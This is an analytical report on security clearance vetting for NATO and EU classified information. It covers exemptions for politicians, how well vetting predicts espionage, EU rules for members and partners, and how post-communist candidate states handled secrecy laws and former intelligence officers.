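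A ten-year inquiry would go back to 1994. It could go back only to 1997 if the authority held interviews, or to 1999 for a NATO SECRET clearance. All three periods begin at least five years after he left the service. Neighbours and employers from the 1990s could describe a hard-working official with his finances in order, but might know nothing of his earlier career.

These periods are only minimums, and some required checks have no clear cut-off date. The security records might include his old personnel file, if it survived and the authority can open it. If his service was part of the armed forces, investigators must verify what he did there and how he left. They must check his education since he turned 18 in 1977, or over another period they judge appropriate, and an intelligence academy would stand out. They must also assess whether past associations expose him to foreign pressure. A diligent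 authority would probably discover his past, but a careless one could miss it and still claim to have covered the required years.

If the authority does find out, his career before 1989 still counts, because most of the criteria cover the past as well as the present and set no time limit. But it is not obvious how it counts. One criterion concerns links with foreign intelligence services that may threaten NATO, and he surely met Soviet officers. However, it exempts associations "authorised in the course of official duty". This exemption was presumably meant for diplomats and intelligence officers from NATO states, but the wording does not specify whose authorisation counts, so he could argue that he met the KGB as part of his job.

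The criterion on espionage has a similar gap, because it does not specify who was spied on. Someone who ran agents in West Germany committed espionage in the ordinary sense of the word, but so did many retired officers of allied services, and NATO presumably does not want to exclude them all.

Two other criteria fit better. The first is deliberately withholding significant information, which he did if he hid his service on the questionnaire or in an interview, however long ago he served. The second is vulnerability to pressure, which may come from former colleagues or from a Russian service that kept copies of the files. He is more vulnerable if he has concealed his past, because they can threaten to expose it. An authority could reasonably clear a former officer who disclosed everything and refuse one who had done the same work and lied about it.

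The first inquiry is particularly important in such a case, because the extra inquiries for renewing a clearance need only cover the time since the previous investigation. His clearance would expire by 2011 at the latest, but if investigators missed his past in 2004, later routine checks would not cover it.

### Renewal, aftercare and exceptions

To renew a clearance, the authority collects a new questionnaire and makes whatever checks national law requires. For COSMIC TOP SECRET, it may also interview the holder. If the case needs a more detailed investigation, it should talk to at least two people who know the holder. Because the interview is optional, a person can keep the highest clearance for fourteen years without being interviewed about changes in their life.

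If a clearance renewal runs late, a NATO body can let its employee keep seeing secrets once the home authority confirms that the process is still under way. The body must accept the risk and review the decision every six months, but the directive does not limit the number of reviews.

Aftercare means continuing to check a person who has been granted a clearance. The directive makes employers responsible for most of it, since they see the person every day. Employers must report security concerns to the authority that issued the clearance, which then decides whether the person keeps it. They should also guard against insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access leaks, steals or damages what they can reach, whether deliberately or through neglect. For example, managers should watch for worrying behaviour, performance reviews should cover security, and access controls should detect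 unauthorised entry to rooms and computers. The precautions also include good management, on the theory that staff who feel well treated are more loyal.

People with clearances should also have to report changes in their personal circumstances. This works only if they are honest, as the case of Benjamin Bishop in Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) illustrates. Bishop, a retired American lieutenant colonel with a Top Secret clearance, was working as a contractor in Hawaii when he began an affair with a Chinese graduate student in 2011. He listed her on the form for disclosing foreign contacts, but under a masculine version of her name. He gave her classified information, including details of nuclear war plans, before his arrest in 2013. Nobody could have found the discrepancy by reading the form alone, but a manager who compared it with Bishop's life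 might have noticed. Aftercare also has to cover the people who run the system, since Herman Simm was spying for Russia while he headed Estonia's National Security Authority.

In wartime, rising tension, operations or a peacetime emergency, a member state or the head of a NATO body can also authorise someone in writing to have access without the usual clearance. The access must be absolutely necessary, and there must be no reasonable doubt about the person. For COSMIC TOP SECRET, the person should, where possible, already have access to NATO SECRET or to national top secrets.

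Two other exceptions apply to more ordinary work. An official can get one-time access to specific papers one level above their clearance if an officer of at least one-star rank, or a civilian equivalent, approves. Interpreters can work with specific COSMIC TOP SECRET information without the right clearance if the task needs a native speaker, even if they come from outside NATO. This takes a lot of trust, but it is hard to see how an alliance could operate in Afghanistan, for example, without such a rule.

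### Ministers, members of parliament and judges

The largest exception covers heads of state and government, ministers, members of parliament and judges, who can see NATO secrets without a clearance if their national law allows it. The directive requires only that they receive a security briefing and have a need-to-know. A government may consult its security authority about a doubtful case but does not have to.

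The usual reason for not vetting members of parliament is that voters chose them to hold the government to account. DCAF's *Vetting of the Members of Parliament* (2021), a brief from a Geneva centre that advises states on democratic control of their security services, applies this argument to the committees that oversee intelligence. If an intelligence service vets the members of these committees, it can help decide who oversees it. It could block a persistent critic by refusing a clearance, or by passing damaging material to whoever makes the decision. Members who hope for a clearance might also scrutinise the government less closely.

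The security objection to these exemptions is that winning an election does not make a person less likely to be in debt, open to blackmail or close to a foreign power. The lack of vetting can also weaken oversight, because an intelligence service that distrusts an unvetted committee may tell it as little as possible. Other allies have a further reason to object, because they may be sharing secrets with a minister whom no state has investigated.

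DCAF found that some NATO members require vetting for members of parliament who need access to classified information, and others do not. Latvia requires it. Its Constitution Protection Bureau investigates, and the National Security Authority, part of the same Bureau, decides. Germany does not require vetting for members of its intelligence oversight committee. States that do not require vetting are the larger group, and they usually rely on an oath of secrecy and the threat of prosecution.

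Estonia's system falls in between. Its members of parliament generally need no vetting, except to see information from foreign intelligence services. The Estonian services investigate, and a parliamentary committee decides. This answers the democratic objection better than the Latvian system does, because a service with a grudge can't refuse a clearance by itself. It is less reassuring where one party dominates parliament, since that party could keep the opposition off the committee.

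According to DCAF, states that do not otherwise vet their members of parliament still require vetting for access to classified information from another NATO or EU member. NATO's directive does not require this. The stricter rule may come from national laws or agreements between two states, and a country might reasonably take fewer risks with another country's secrets.

Most of this debate concerns members of parliament, but ministers usually see more classified information. The argument about oversight applies less well to ministers, because they run the government rather than scrutinise it. A better argument for exempting them is that vetting would give an unelected officer a veto over who serves in the cabinet. The officer may also work for the minister being vetted, which would make a negative finding awkward to deliver. A state could limit the veto by letting a minister who fails vetting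 stay in office without access to certain papers, though a defence or foreign minister could hardly do the job that way. A Hungarian foreign minister, whose office is among those the directive leaves to national law, was later suspected of leaking.

### How well does vetting predict spying?

Most known American spies had a clearance when they started. Herbig used open sources such as press reports, court papers and books to study 209 Americans involved in espionage or closely related offences between 1947 and 2015. Of these, 138 held a clearance when they began, including 95 at Top Secret or above. Another 62 had none, and clearance was unknown for the remaining nine. Many of the 62 still depended on someone's authorised access, since 21 had an accomplice who could see classified information and ten used their own memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see.

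These figures don't show that vetting fails. People with clearances have far more opportunity to spy, so they would make up most of the spies even if vetting rejected nearly every bad candidate. The study also covers only known cases and has no comparison group of cleared people who stayed loyal. It therefore can't show how much more often spies had debts, drinking problems or foreign relatives, which an authority would need to know to weigh the criteria.

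The study shows where the criteria might miss people. Unexplained wealth is one of NATO's warning signs, but 68 percent of the 67 Americans who began spying after 1989 received no payment. Just over half of that group were 40 or older when they started. Many had probably held clearances for years by then, and no investigation at 25 could have detected a decision made at 45. This is a strong argument for spending more on aftercare.

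Other spies were already working for a foreign power when they got their clearances. Cuban intelligence recruited Walter Kendall Myers and told him to find work in Washington with access to secrets. He became an analyst at the State Department, with a Secret and later a Top Secret clearance, and he and his wife spied for Cuba for about thirty years. The couple had grown marijuana in their basement and made illegal trips to Cuba, both of which investigators look for.

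Investigators also struggle to identify spies because spies are so rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by a committee of American scientists, works through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. The committee was studying the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, but the arithmetic applies to any form of screening. The example assumes an accuracy score of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The committee did not expect the polygraph to be that accurate.

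| How the test is set | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To spare loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The share of people failing the test who are spies is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the proportion of spies among the staff, *d* is the chance that a spy fails and *f* is the chance that a loyal employee fails. With the first setting, *p* is 0.001, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16, which gives a share of about 0.5 percent. About 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does. For half of those who fail to be spies, the test would have to cut its false alarms from 1,598 to eight and still catch as many spies. The second setting produces far fewer false alarms, but only by letting most of the spies pass.

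Background investigation has one advantage over the polygraph, which is that investigators can follow up what they find. They can use bank records to confirm that a candidate has debts, for example, but most people in debt never sell secrets. The committee doubted that past behaviour such as drug use could predict something as different as spying. It found that none of the alternatives to the polygraph, including background investigations and questionnaires, had been shown to work better. It thought that combining several methods might help, but found no serious research on this.

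There was also little evidence about screening itself. The committee based its estimates of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies, all of which tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. Only one field study dealt directly with screening job applicants, and it was flawed.

Screening can be useful even if it catches few spies. The National Research Council thought the polygraph probably deterred some breaches and some unsuitable applicants, and led other people to confess, partly because people believed it worked. Background investigations may well have similar effects, and they also give a state grounds to reject people who are careless or dishonest, even if they would never have spied. The council worried that officials who trusted a test too much might relax other precautions, such as periodic reinvestigation and watching for breaches at work.

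## What does the EU ask of members, candidates and partner states?

The EU had few secrets of its own until it took on defence tasks. In December 1999 its leaders promised that by 2003 the members would be able to send up to 60,000 troops abroad together. Such a force would need intelligence and plans, some of them from NATO, and NATO would not pass secrets to an organisation without a system for protecting them. Javier Solana was responsible for building one. He had been NATO's secretary general until October 1999, when he became the EU's foreign policy chief and Secretary-General of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member governments meet.

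Solana's first rules, of 27 July 2000, covered only the Council's own staff, the General Secretariat. In August the Council removed classified papers on defence and crisis management from the public's right to see EU documents. The Netherlands, Sweden and Finland voted against this, and the Netherlands and the European Parliament challenged it in court. They had a fair point, because the change exempted a whole class of papers, including harmless ones. A general law on access to documents replaced the August decision in 2001.

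The Council of the EU's *Council Decision adopting the Council's security regulations* (2001) extended the rules to national ministries from 1 December that year. Ministers expected most EU papers classified CONFIDENTIEL, the second-lowest level, or above to concern defence policy. The new regulations replaced Solana's rules and two older, narrower measures, one of them a clearance procedure for the staff who ran an encrypted message network. The test for clearing people was close to NATO's 1955 test and used the same phrase, "unquestioned loyalty". American ideas about vetting, which British officials had resisted half a century earlier, thus became the EU's standard.

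### Four levels, again

The Council of the EU rewrote its security rules in 2011, replacing "unquestioned loyalty" with a test of loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability. Its *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013), usually cited as Decision 2013/488/EU, revised the rules again but kept that test. It defines EU classified information as anything that carries one of four EU markings. A document can be classified because its disclosure could harm the EU or just one member state.

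| Level | Harm from disclosure | Clearance needed | Who approves encryption products |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRÈS SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave prejudice to essential interests | Yes | The Council |
| SECRET UE/EU SECRET | Serious harm to essential interests | Yes | The Council |
| CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL | Harm to essential interests | Yes | The Council's Secretary-General, or a member's own authority for its national systems |
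| RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED | Disadvantage to the interests of the EU or a member | No | As for CONFIDENTIEL |

Each EU classification level corresponds to one NATO level. Companies can handle information at the middle two levels if they hold a clearance for their premises, but no classified contract may involve the top level. A collection of documents may need more protection than any single document in it.

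### What binds a member

The Council adopted the 2013 decision under a treaty article that lets it settle its own procedures. That is a weak basis for regulating how national ministries protect classified information, and the wording reflects this. The minimum standards "apply to" the Council and its staff, while members are to respect them in accordance with their national laws. Members "should" designate a National Security Authority, whereas NATO's 1997 agreement requires one.

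The members strengthened this by signing a separate agreement among themselves in May 2011. Each promised to give classified information exchanged in the EU's interests protection equivalent to the Council's. The promise also covers papers that one member hands directly to another. Every member had to approve the agreement under its own procedures, and it took effect only in December 2015. For the fourteen years before that, the members' duty to protect one another's classified information rested largely on the Council's decisions and on national law.

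The duties of a National Security Authority are much the same as under NATO's policy. They include overseeing inspections of national bodies and ensuring that people with access at CONFIDENTIEL or above have a clearance. But the EU has no equivalent of NATO's 24-month inspection interval for the most sensitive registries. The authority also answers clearance requests from EU bodies, and the decision makes it responsible for programmes to reduce the risk of leaks and for coordination with other national authorities.

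The EU lists eleven principal criteria for vetting, where NATO lists fourteen. The eleven do not include finances or health, but authorities may consider both where national law allows, and an investigation for top-level clearance should cover the person's finances. The look-back periods are the same as NATO's.

The EU is stricter than NATO about renewing clearances. A top-level EU clearance must be reviewed within five years, compared with seven at NATO, and the review must cover the same matters as the original investigation. If the review runs late, the national authority can extend the old clearance by up to twelve months. After that, the person must move to work that needs no clearance, whereas NATO sets no such deadline for the staff of its own bodies. An official who reads both organisations' top-level papers must therefore meet the EU's timetable.

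These rules also contain a large exemption for national staff, who may have access without a clearance if they are "duly authorised by virtue of their functions" under national law. The decision does not list which functions qualify, so each country decides for itself whether ministers and judges need vetting, as it does at NATO.

The home country investigates the Council's own employees, and the General Secretariat decides whether to give them access to classified information. The country's National Security Authority tells the Secretariat whether it can give an assurance that nothing adverse is known about the person. If it cannot, the employee may ask for a hearing, but if the authority confirms the outcome, the Secretariat must refuse access. The Secretariat can also suspend an employee's access itself when it learns of a risk, but it cannot do so for a national delegate in the same meeting.

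### The Security Committee and its visits

The Council's Security Committee is made up of the members' National Security Authorities, and the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service also attend. The Council's Secretary-General or a delegate chairs it. The committee recommends policies to the Council and can agree guidelines itself. In 2026 it also worked on opinions about a proposed EU space agency and a law on moving military equipment across borders, according to the Austrian parliament's register of Council papers for the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

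The committee recommends a yearly programme of visits to members, EU agencies and outside states, and the Council approves it. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2011) called this an inspection programme, and the 2013 text renamed it an assessment visit programme. The gentler name fits because members take part in their own assessments. The Secretary-General assesses a member's offices "jointly and in agreement with" its National Security Authority. The visitors can report faults, but the decision gives them no power to order corrections.

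Agencies have less say, since the Secretary-General needs no such agreement to visit them. Some of these visits are joint. In February 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) received a report on a visit to the EU's asylum agency by Council staff, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service. Each office that receives classified papers, even an asylum agency, is another place from which they can leak.

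### Outside states

An outside state has no right to EU classified information. Before sharing any, the EU normally concludes a security of information agreement with the state, its equivalent of NATO's security agreements with partners. The state must promise to protect the information at least as stringently as the Council does. For exchanges that will rarely go above RESTREINT, the Secretary-General can make a simpler administrative arrangement instead.

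Even after an agreement is signed, the security authorities on both sides must be satisfied that the recipient can protect the information before any is released. The EU can check this through assessment visits. The Council then decides case by case whether to release its own information, considering the content, the recipient's need-to-know and the advantage to the EU. If someone else created the information, the General Secretariat must first obtain the originator's written consent.

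In 2001 the Council of the EU's regulations set out three levels of cooperation with outside states, each with its own guidelines. The first level was for states whose security rules closely resembled the EU's, the second for those whose rules differed markedly, and the third for occasional dealings with states whose rules the EU could not assess. With the third level, the EU realistically accepted that it would sometimes want to share secrets with governments it could not check, for example during a crisis abroad.

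The defence partnerships that the EU has signed in recent years do not replace a security agreement. The Council of the EU (2025) listed the planned partnership with India on a November agenda as a "non-binding instrument", which can state an intention to exchange classified information without creating a legal duty to protect it. Britain and Canada already had security agreements with the EU, dating from 2020 and 2017, when they signed partnerships in May and June 2025. India had none, and the EU planned to negotiate one separately. The distinction matters more now that a partnership can also open the way to joint arms purchases under SAFE, the EU's €150 billion defence loan scheme, because the buyers may have to share classified specifications.

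### Ukraine as a partner and a candidate

A candidate for EU membership is legally still an outside state, and any access it has to EU classified information comes through its security agreement. Ukraine signed its agreement in June 2005, seventeen years before it became a candidate, and the agreement took effect in 2007. Ukraine therefore agreed to protect EU classified information long before its membership was seriously discussed, as Finland did with NATO.

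The EU's agreement with Ukraine matches Ukraine's classification markings to the EU's four levels. Each side must protect the information it receives, use it only for the agreed purpose and get the provider's consent before passing it on. Anyone who receives information above the lowest level needs a security clearance. The Security Service of Ukraine, the country's domestic security and counter-intelligence agency, is Ukraine's responsible authority and works out the detailed arrangements with the security offices of the Council and the Commission.

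A powerful security service is well placed to do the task because it has investigators and can reach into other ministries. But the partner then depends on how well that service vets itself. In July 2022, less than a month after Ukraine became a candidate, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy removed the head of Ukraine's security service. He reported that more than 60 employees of the service and the prosecutor's office had stayed in occupied territory and were working against the state. The war gives Ukraine unusually strong reasons to find such people, and gives Russia similar reasons to recruit them. It is therefore unclear from the number alone whether Ukraine's vetting was worse than other countries' or the invasion exposed more of its failures.

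The EU opened accession talks with Ukraine in June 2024. The negotiating chapter on foreign, security and defence policy covers the protection of classified information, and the Commission reviews whether a candidate's law and institutions are ready. All EU members must agree before a chapter is closed, so any one of them can block that step, just as any NATO member can block an accession to NATO.

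Once a candidate joins, the Council no longer decides whether to release each paper to it. Its ministers and officials sit in the meetings, and its delegates receive Council papers on the same need-to-know terms as other members' delegates. The Council's rules apply to it from the day it joins as part of EU law, so it should not face a gap like the 141 days Finland spent in NATO before the alliance's information agreement took effect for it. Croatia joined on 1 July 2013, while the 2011 rules were in force. The Council brought the new decision into effect on 15 October, the day it was published, and gave Croatia's accession as the reason for the hurry.

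### Why Cyprus could not see NATO's papers

The EU and NATO signed a security agreement on 14 March 2003. It is part of the Berlin Plus arrangements, under which the EU can use NATO's planning staff and equipment for its own military operations. Each organisation promised to protect the other's classified information and not to pass it to outsiders without consent.

Information given to the EU normally goes to all its members, but some of them had no security agreement with NATO. In December 2002 EU leaders therefore accepted that NATO's classified information would go only to EU members that belonged to NATO or its Partnership for Peace, and had consequently signed security agreements with the alliance. Neutral states such as Austria, Finland, Ireland and Sweden met this condition as partners, but Cyprus and Malta, which joined the EU in May 2004, did not. Malta could meet it after returning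 to the Partnership for Peace in 2008, which left Cyprus as the only EU member that could not.

The condition is reasonable as a security rule, since an alliance should not send secrets to a government that has not promised to protect them. But Cyprus could not meet it by improving its own security. Joining the partnership requires the consent of every NATO member, and Turkey, which does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus and has kept troops in the north of the island since 1974, would not give it. There was also opposition within Cyprus. In 2011 its parliament voted to apply, but President Demetris Christofias, who opposed membership, refused to do so.

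Suppose Council staff write a CONFIDENTIEL paper on threats to the EU's military operation in Bosnia, which relies on Berlin Plus, and the paper includes a paragraph supplied by NATO. An Austrian official with a clearance and a need-to-know can read all of it. A Cypriot official with the same clearance cannot read NATO's paragraph, although the EU trusts Cyprus with EU secrets at every level. A Ukrainian official cannot read any of it unless the Council decides to release the paper, and NATO would also have to consent to the release of its paragraph.

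Turkey refused to discuss most security business with Cyprus in the room, and other EU members would not hold formal meetings without Cyprus. For years NATO and EU ambassadors could formally discuss little beyond the Bosnian operation, though most of their governments belonged to both organisations. In Afghanistan and Kosovo, EU police missions worked near NATO troops without a general agreement between the organisations to support the missions, and staff there made local arrangements. Cyprus also blocked closer Turkish ties with the European Defence Agency, the EU body for joint arms projects.

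The condition was meant to exclude governments that could not keep secrets, but it excluded one whose neighbour would not admit it. The restriction probably also moved some exchanges into informal conversation, where no registry records who heard what.

### When a member fails

The two organisations have different legal foundations but treat a careless member in nearly the same way.

| | EU | NATO |
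|---|---|---|
| What binds members | The Council's decision on its own procedures, and the members' agreement of 2011 | The 1997 treaty, and a policy that the North Atlantic Council approves |
| Who checks members | Their own authorities, and the Council's security staff by agreement with them | Their own authorities, and the NATO Office of Security |
| Who checks outside states | Visiting teams under a programme that the Council approves | The NATO Office of Security |
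| Penalty for a careless member | None in the decision | None in the treaty |
| Penalty for a careless partner | No further releases | No further releases |

The EU's rules are clearest about what must happen after a leak. Anyone who suspects a breach must report it immediately. If information may have reached unauthorised people, the competent authority must tell the originator, assess the damage and prevent a repetition. People immediately concerned with the breach must not investigate it. The person responsible may face disciplinary action or prosecution. The Secretary-General can order an investigation and ask national authorities for help.

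This assumes that the leak comes from an individual and that the national authority wants to find the source. The procedure works badly if the suspect is a minister, or if the government itself approved the disclosure, because the investigators then answer to the people they should investigate. The decision also provides no way to suspend a member's access, which became important when suspicion fell on Hungary.

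Unlike NATO, the EU has a court that can fine members for breaking EU law. But the court has little jurisdiction over foreign and security policy, where many of the classified papers originate, and the Council's decision repeatedly defers to national law. A case against a member for poor document security would be legally uncertain and would take years, too long to protect the information at risk.

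### The rules under revision

Until recently the Council mostly changed the 2013 decision to keep its appendices current. *Council Decision (EU) 2019/2247* (2019) updated the two appendices on classification markings and security authorities after Sweden changed its own. *Decisión (UE) 2025/1540 del Consejo* (2025), cited here in its Spanish version, amended the same appendices in July 2025 after a notification from Belgium. These small changes help a registry clerk in Lisbon, for example, find out what a Belgian marking means and whom to call about it.

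A complete replacement for the EU's 2013 security rules is well advanced. The Security Committee approved a text in November 2025 because no delegation had objected, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2025). The Council has withheld almost all of the draft. The few changes it has disclosed include wording that applies the rules more consistently to discussing classified information, as well as handling and storing it. The Council says the draft also has an article on the cyber defence of computer systems that carry this information. Lawyers and translators were due to finalise the text on 8 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026). By 6 October, officials had drafted a declaration for the minutes of the Council meeting that would adopt it. The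 2013 rules apply until the new decision takes effect.

Most EU institutions and agencies have their own information security rules, but some small bodies have none. The Council, the Commission and the diplomatic service have promised to apply equivalent standards, but a document that moves between EU offices can still become subject to different rules. In March 2022 the Commission proposed a single regulation for all EU institutions and agencies, which the European Parliament and the Council would have to adopt jointly. EUmonitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119* (2022) reproduces the proposal's definitions, under which access to EU classified information would depend on a decision by a security authority.

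More than four and a half years later, national officials were still drafting. By the end of 2025, the Security Committee had endorsed a section on managing classified documents. The Council of the EU's *Security Committee (CSC), 29-30 June 2026* (2026) shows that revised sections on personnel, companies and computer systems were on the committee's agenda that month, along with a report on the previous year's incidents and compromises. The section on companies was revised again in September.

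The committee has also been drafting a new article on classified meetings. Its staff circulated a first draft in April 2026 and revised it in June, September and October after comments from Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and others. The latest version was due for discussion on 5 November. Meetings are hard to regulate because a minister can repeat what was said without copying a document or leaving a trace in a registry. Even so, the regulation would bind the EU's institutions and agencies but leave national governments to vet their own ministers.

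## How did post-communist candidates deal with new secrecy laws and old intelligence officers?

The post-communist candidates had to write NATO's and the EU's requirements into national law, often in a hurry, and then decide which of their existing officials to trust with classified information. By November 2002, when NATO met in Prague to choose its next members, twelve states in central and eastern Europe had joined the alliance or were candidates. Ten of them had laws giving citizens a right to see official documents, and eleven had laws restricting access to sensitive ones.

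| Which law came first | Countries, with the year of the secrecy law and then of the access law |
|---|---|
| Secrecy law | Czech Republic (1998, 1999), Estonia (1999, 2000), Latvia (1997, 1998), Lithuania (1995, 2000), Poland (1999, 2001) |
| Access law | Bulgaria (2002, 2000), Hungary (1995, 1992), Romania (2002, 2001), Slovakia (2001, 2000) |
| Both in the same year | Albania (1999) |
| No access law yet | Slovenia (secrecy law 2001), Macedonia (no known secrecy law) |

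Eight of the eleven secrecy laws date from 1998 or later, when NATO was about to admit its first post-communist members or had begun preparing others through the Membership Action Plan. The timing suggests that NATO's demands mattered a great deal, although Hungary, Latvia and Lithuania had legislated earlier. Secrecy laws reversed the new openness in four countries at most. In five others, parliament passed an access-to-information law even though a secrecy law was already in place.

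### The Romanian Senate in April 2002

Romania, one of the four, brought its access law into force in December 2001. The Constitutional Court had struck down an earlier secrecy bill on procedural grounds, and a second version reached the Senate the following spring.

According to a Bucharest newspaper, Colonel Constantin Raicu of the Romanian Intelligence Service, the domestic agency, told the Senate's legal committee on 3 April 2002 that signals had come from Brussels that morning. He said that NATO might become critical of Romania if the secrecy bill did not pass before 16 April, and that any wording would do as long as it passed quickly. The senators approved the text that the lower house had already adopted, and the law appeared in the official gazette on 12 April.

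The senators could not check the message, and the colonel who delivered it was not neutral. Under the Parliament of Romania's *Law No. 182 of April 12, 2002* (2002), the colonel's service sets the national standards for protecting classified information, subject to the approval of the National Security Authority. Under the same article, NATO's standards prevail wherever the two conflict. Romanians could not read NATO's standards because NATO did not publish them.

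The law forbids officials to classify information to hide crimes or administrative errors, and anyone may challenge a classification in court. But it also creates a protected category below state secrets for information that could harm any legal person, public or private, which could cover a lot of ordinary business. The campaign group Article 19 called the law's restrictions "incredibly broad".

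Other candidate countries had similar disputes. Slovakia's cabinet withdrew a secrecy bill in February 2001 after protests, then got another through parliament in May. Members of several Bulgarian parties challenged their country's secrecy law in the constitutional court a month after it passed. In Poland, the ombudsman questioned the rules on who could get a clearance, and judges complained about investigators looking into their private lives.

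### Did NATO require so much secrecy?

Critics suspected that governments were using NATO as a pretext for laws they wanted anyway. The best evidence for this comes from Jan Mojzis, the first head of Slovakia's vetting office, whose job was to satisfy NATO. In an interview with Vrazda (2001), *Slovak Security Office Director Discusses System of Security Screening*, he said that Spain had five items in its highest category of secrets, while Slovak law listed 21 whole areas, which would mean tens of thousands of documents. He thought three or four would be enough. He believed that incompetent people had drawn up the lists and that such lists were a habit of former Soviet-bloc countries. Protecting everything on them to NATO's standards would have brought the Slovak administration to a halt.

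Some also suspected that NATO's policy itself favoured secrecy too much. The alliance had written it at the height of the early Cold War, and it included the vague RESTRICTED level that Norway and Denmark had tried to abolish in the 1950s. Some candidates put similarly broad rules into laws covering their whole government. In Slovenia, for example, officials could mark a document restricted if disclosing it might harm an agency's work.

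NATO made this suspicion hard to answer. In February 2002 its Office of Security refused to release the policy, which was unclassified, saying that only people who needed it for official NATO purposes could have it. A democracy can justify keeping secrets if it has openly debated the rules for keeping them, but NATO withheld these rules even though they affected people's access to government papers and their chances of a government job.

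There are still good reasons for strict rules. No ally will hand over a war plan if the recipient's courts could order its release. Canada's justice minister made much the same argument in 2001 to defend limits on the country's access-to-information law. A candidate also needed legal authority to investigate its officials and punish leaks. Because the least careful member does the most damage, allies had reason to insist on laws that covered every ministry. But NATO could have met all these needs without hiding the standard from the people who had to live under it.

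NATO has since become more open. Its 2020 security policy and its directive on personnel security are both public, and their requirements apply to NATO's own information, so Finland could comply through its act on foreign secrets. This suggests that much of the breadth of the candidates' laws was their own choice, but the 2020 text doesn't show what NATO officials asked for in April 2002, when the broader 1955 policy was still in force.

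### The case for keeping old officers

Post-communist candidates could pass new secrecy laws, but most of their experienced intelligence officers had served the old regime. In *Intelligence Reform in Europe's Emerging Democracies*, Watts argues for keeping some of them. The new states had little money or technology for spying, but they had officers with human sources, some of them in regions where terrorism and trafficking flourished. Each source trusted a particular officer, so dismissing that officer usually meant losing the source. Watts was advising the Romanian government when he wrote this, which gave him a reason to defend countries that had kept such officers.

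The danger was that some officers had kept their old loyalties or that Moscow could blackmail them. Soviet control had been close, and it did not end everywhere in 1989. Czechoslovakia's foreign intelligence branch kept taking tasks from the KGB, the Soviet security service, until the Soviet Union collapsed. Watts also records that Slovakia sent officers to Moscow and welcomed Russian instructors until at least July 1996.

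Concern about old intelligence officers arose before the first three candidates, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, joined NATO in 1999. The New York Times' *Bigger Nato, Less Security?*, published in January 1998, reported that the Clinton administration had concluded that the three countries' services had removed enough people to be reliable. The administration rejected a proposal for extra screening of the staff they would send to NATO headquarters. A senior American official argued that these officers' knowledge of the Russians made them more alert to the threat. Critics in Washington and Brussels thought the administration was too anxious to avoid treating the newcomers as second-class allies. One American intelligence official accepted that the Poles might be loyal to Poland but wondered how easily someone could bribe them.

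That last worry was reasonable, but Herbig's American cases show that people with no communist past also sell secrets. A screening rule aimed at old officers would have done little to stop younger officers with debts from selling them.

### Slovakia dismisses its chief vetter

In November 2002 NATO invited seven more states to join, and it admitted them on 29 March 2004. Between those dates, two of them had public disputes about the people who would handle NATO's secrets.

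Slovakia founded its vetting office, the National Security Office, as a condition of entry. It opened in November 2001 under Mojzis, who was not yet 30 and had run the analysis department of the Slovak Intelligence Service. Between 15,000 and 20,000 people needed screening. The law did not bar former members of the StB, the communist secret police, so Mojzis promised to examine each one for exposure to blackmail, links with foreign services and shady business ties. His office employed one former StB member, a cipher specialist.

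In August 2003 Prime Minister Mikulas Dzurinda announced that a hostile "group" was trying to discredit the intelligence service and his party. An opposition politician published seven names that Dzurinda supposedly had in mind, including Mojzis. Dzurinda did not confirm the list, but he soon said he had lost all trust in Mojzis and spoke vaguely of political and economic interests. On 10 September he asked the cabinet to dismiss Mojzis, but lost the vote because two coalition parties found his reasons unconvincing. He then sacked his defence minister, Ivan Simko, for refusing to support him. The cabinet removed Mojzis on 2 October. By then Dzurinda had accused Mojzis of corruption but refused to give evidence or details, according to The Irish Times' *Slovakia sacks head of security watchdog*.

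RFE/RL (2003), an American-funded broadcaster, reported that American and British diplomats backed the office and that the head of the NATO Office of Security visited Bratislava during the row. A British newsletter, *Jane's Intelligence Digest*, claimed that NATO's secretary general, George Robertson, had advised members to suspend ratification of Slovakia's membership and limit their contacts with Slovaks. Both sides denied this, and no later events support it.

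*Recent scandals open a political Pandora's Box* (Fila, 2003) reports both the accusations against Mojzis and his own explanation. His office had found security risks in KISS, a company with a contract to build a data network for the government. Mojzis said that early in 2002 Dzurinda privately asked him to change the office's position so that KISS could still do the non-confidential part of the work, worth about €19 million, and that he refused. He said the head of an IT company later offered him a bribe of about €3.6 million through a friend, which he also refused.

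Dzurinda denied the allegations and asked why Mojzis had not gone to the police. Mojzis replied that he could not have proved them. KISS's director pointed out that Dzurinda's cabinet had followed Mojzis's advice and cancelled the contract in April 2002. The cancellation weakens Mojzis's story, though it does not rule out an earlier request. Others accused Mojzis of favouring a rival firm, Ditec, which denied having passed his office's security check.

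Mojzis's office also accused the intelligence service of passing material from his own vetting file to the prime minister. An analyst quoted in *SIS and NBÚ at war* (Pisárová, 2003) noted that people in the service who had failed to get clearances might want Mojzis gone. A prosecutor later found that the service had supplied a document of its own and nothing from the file, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Prosecution in case of alleged NBÚ information leak stopped* (2003).

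Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, but either way the affair reveals a weakness in the system's design. A vetting office can end a minister's career or cost a company a large contract, so powerful people have reasons to seek control of it. Slovakia let the cabinet dismiss the office's head by majority vote without showing cause. Cabinet members were themselves exempt from vetting, an issue American officials had already raised with Mojzis in 2001.

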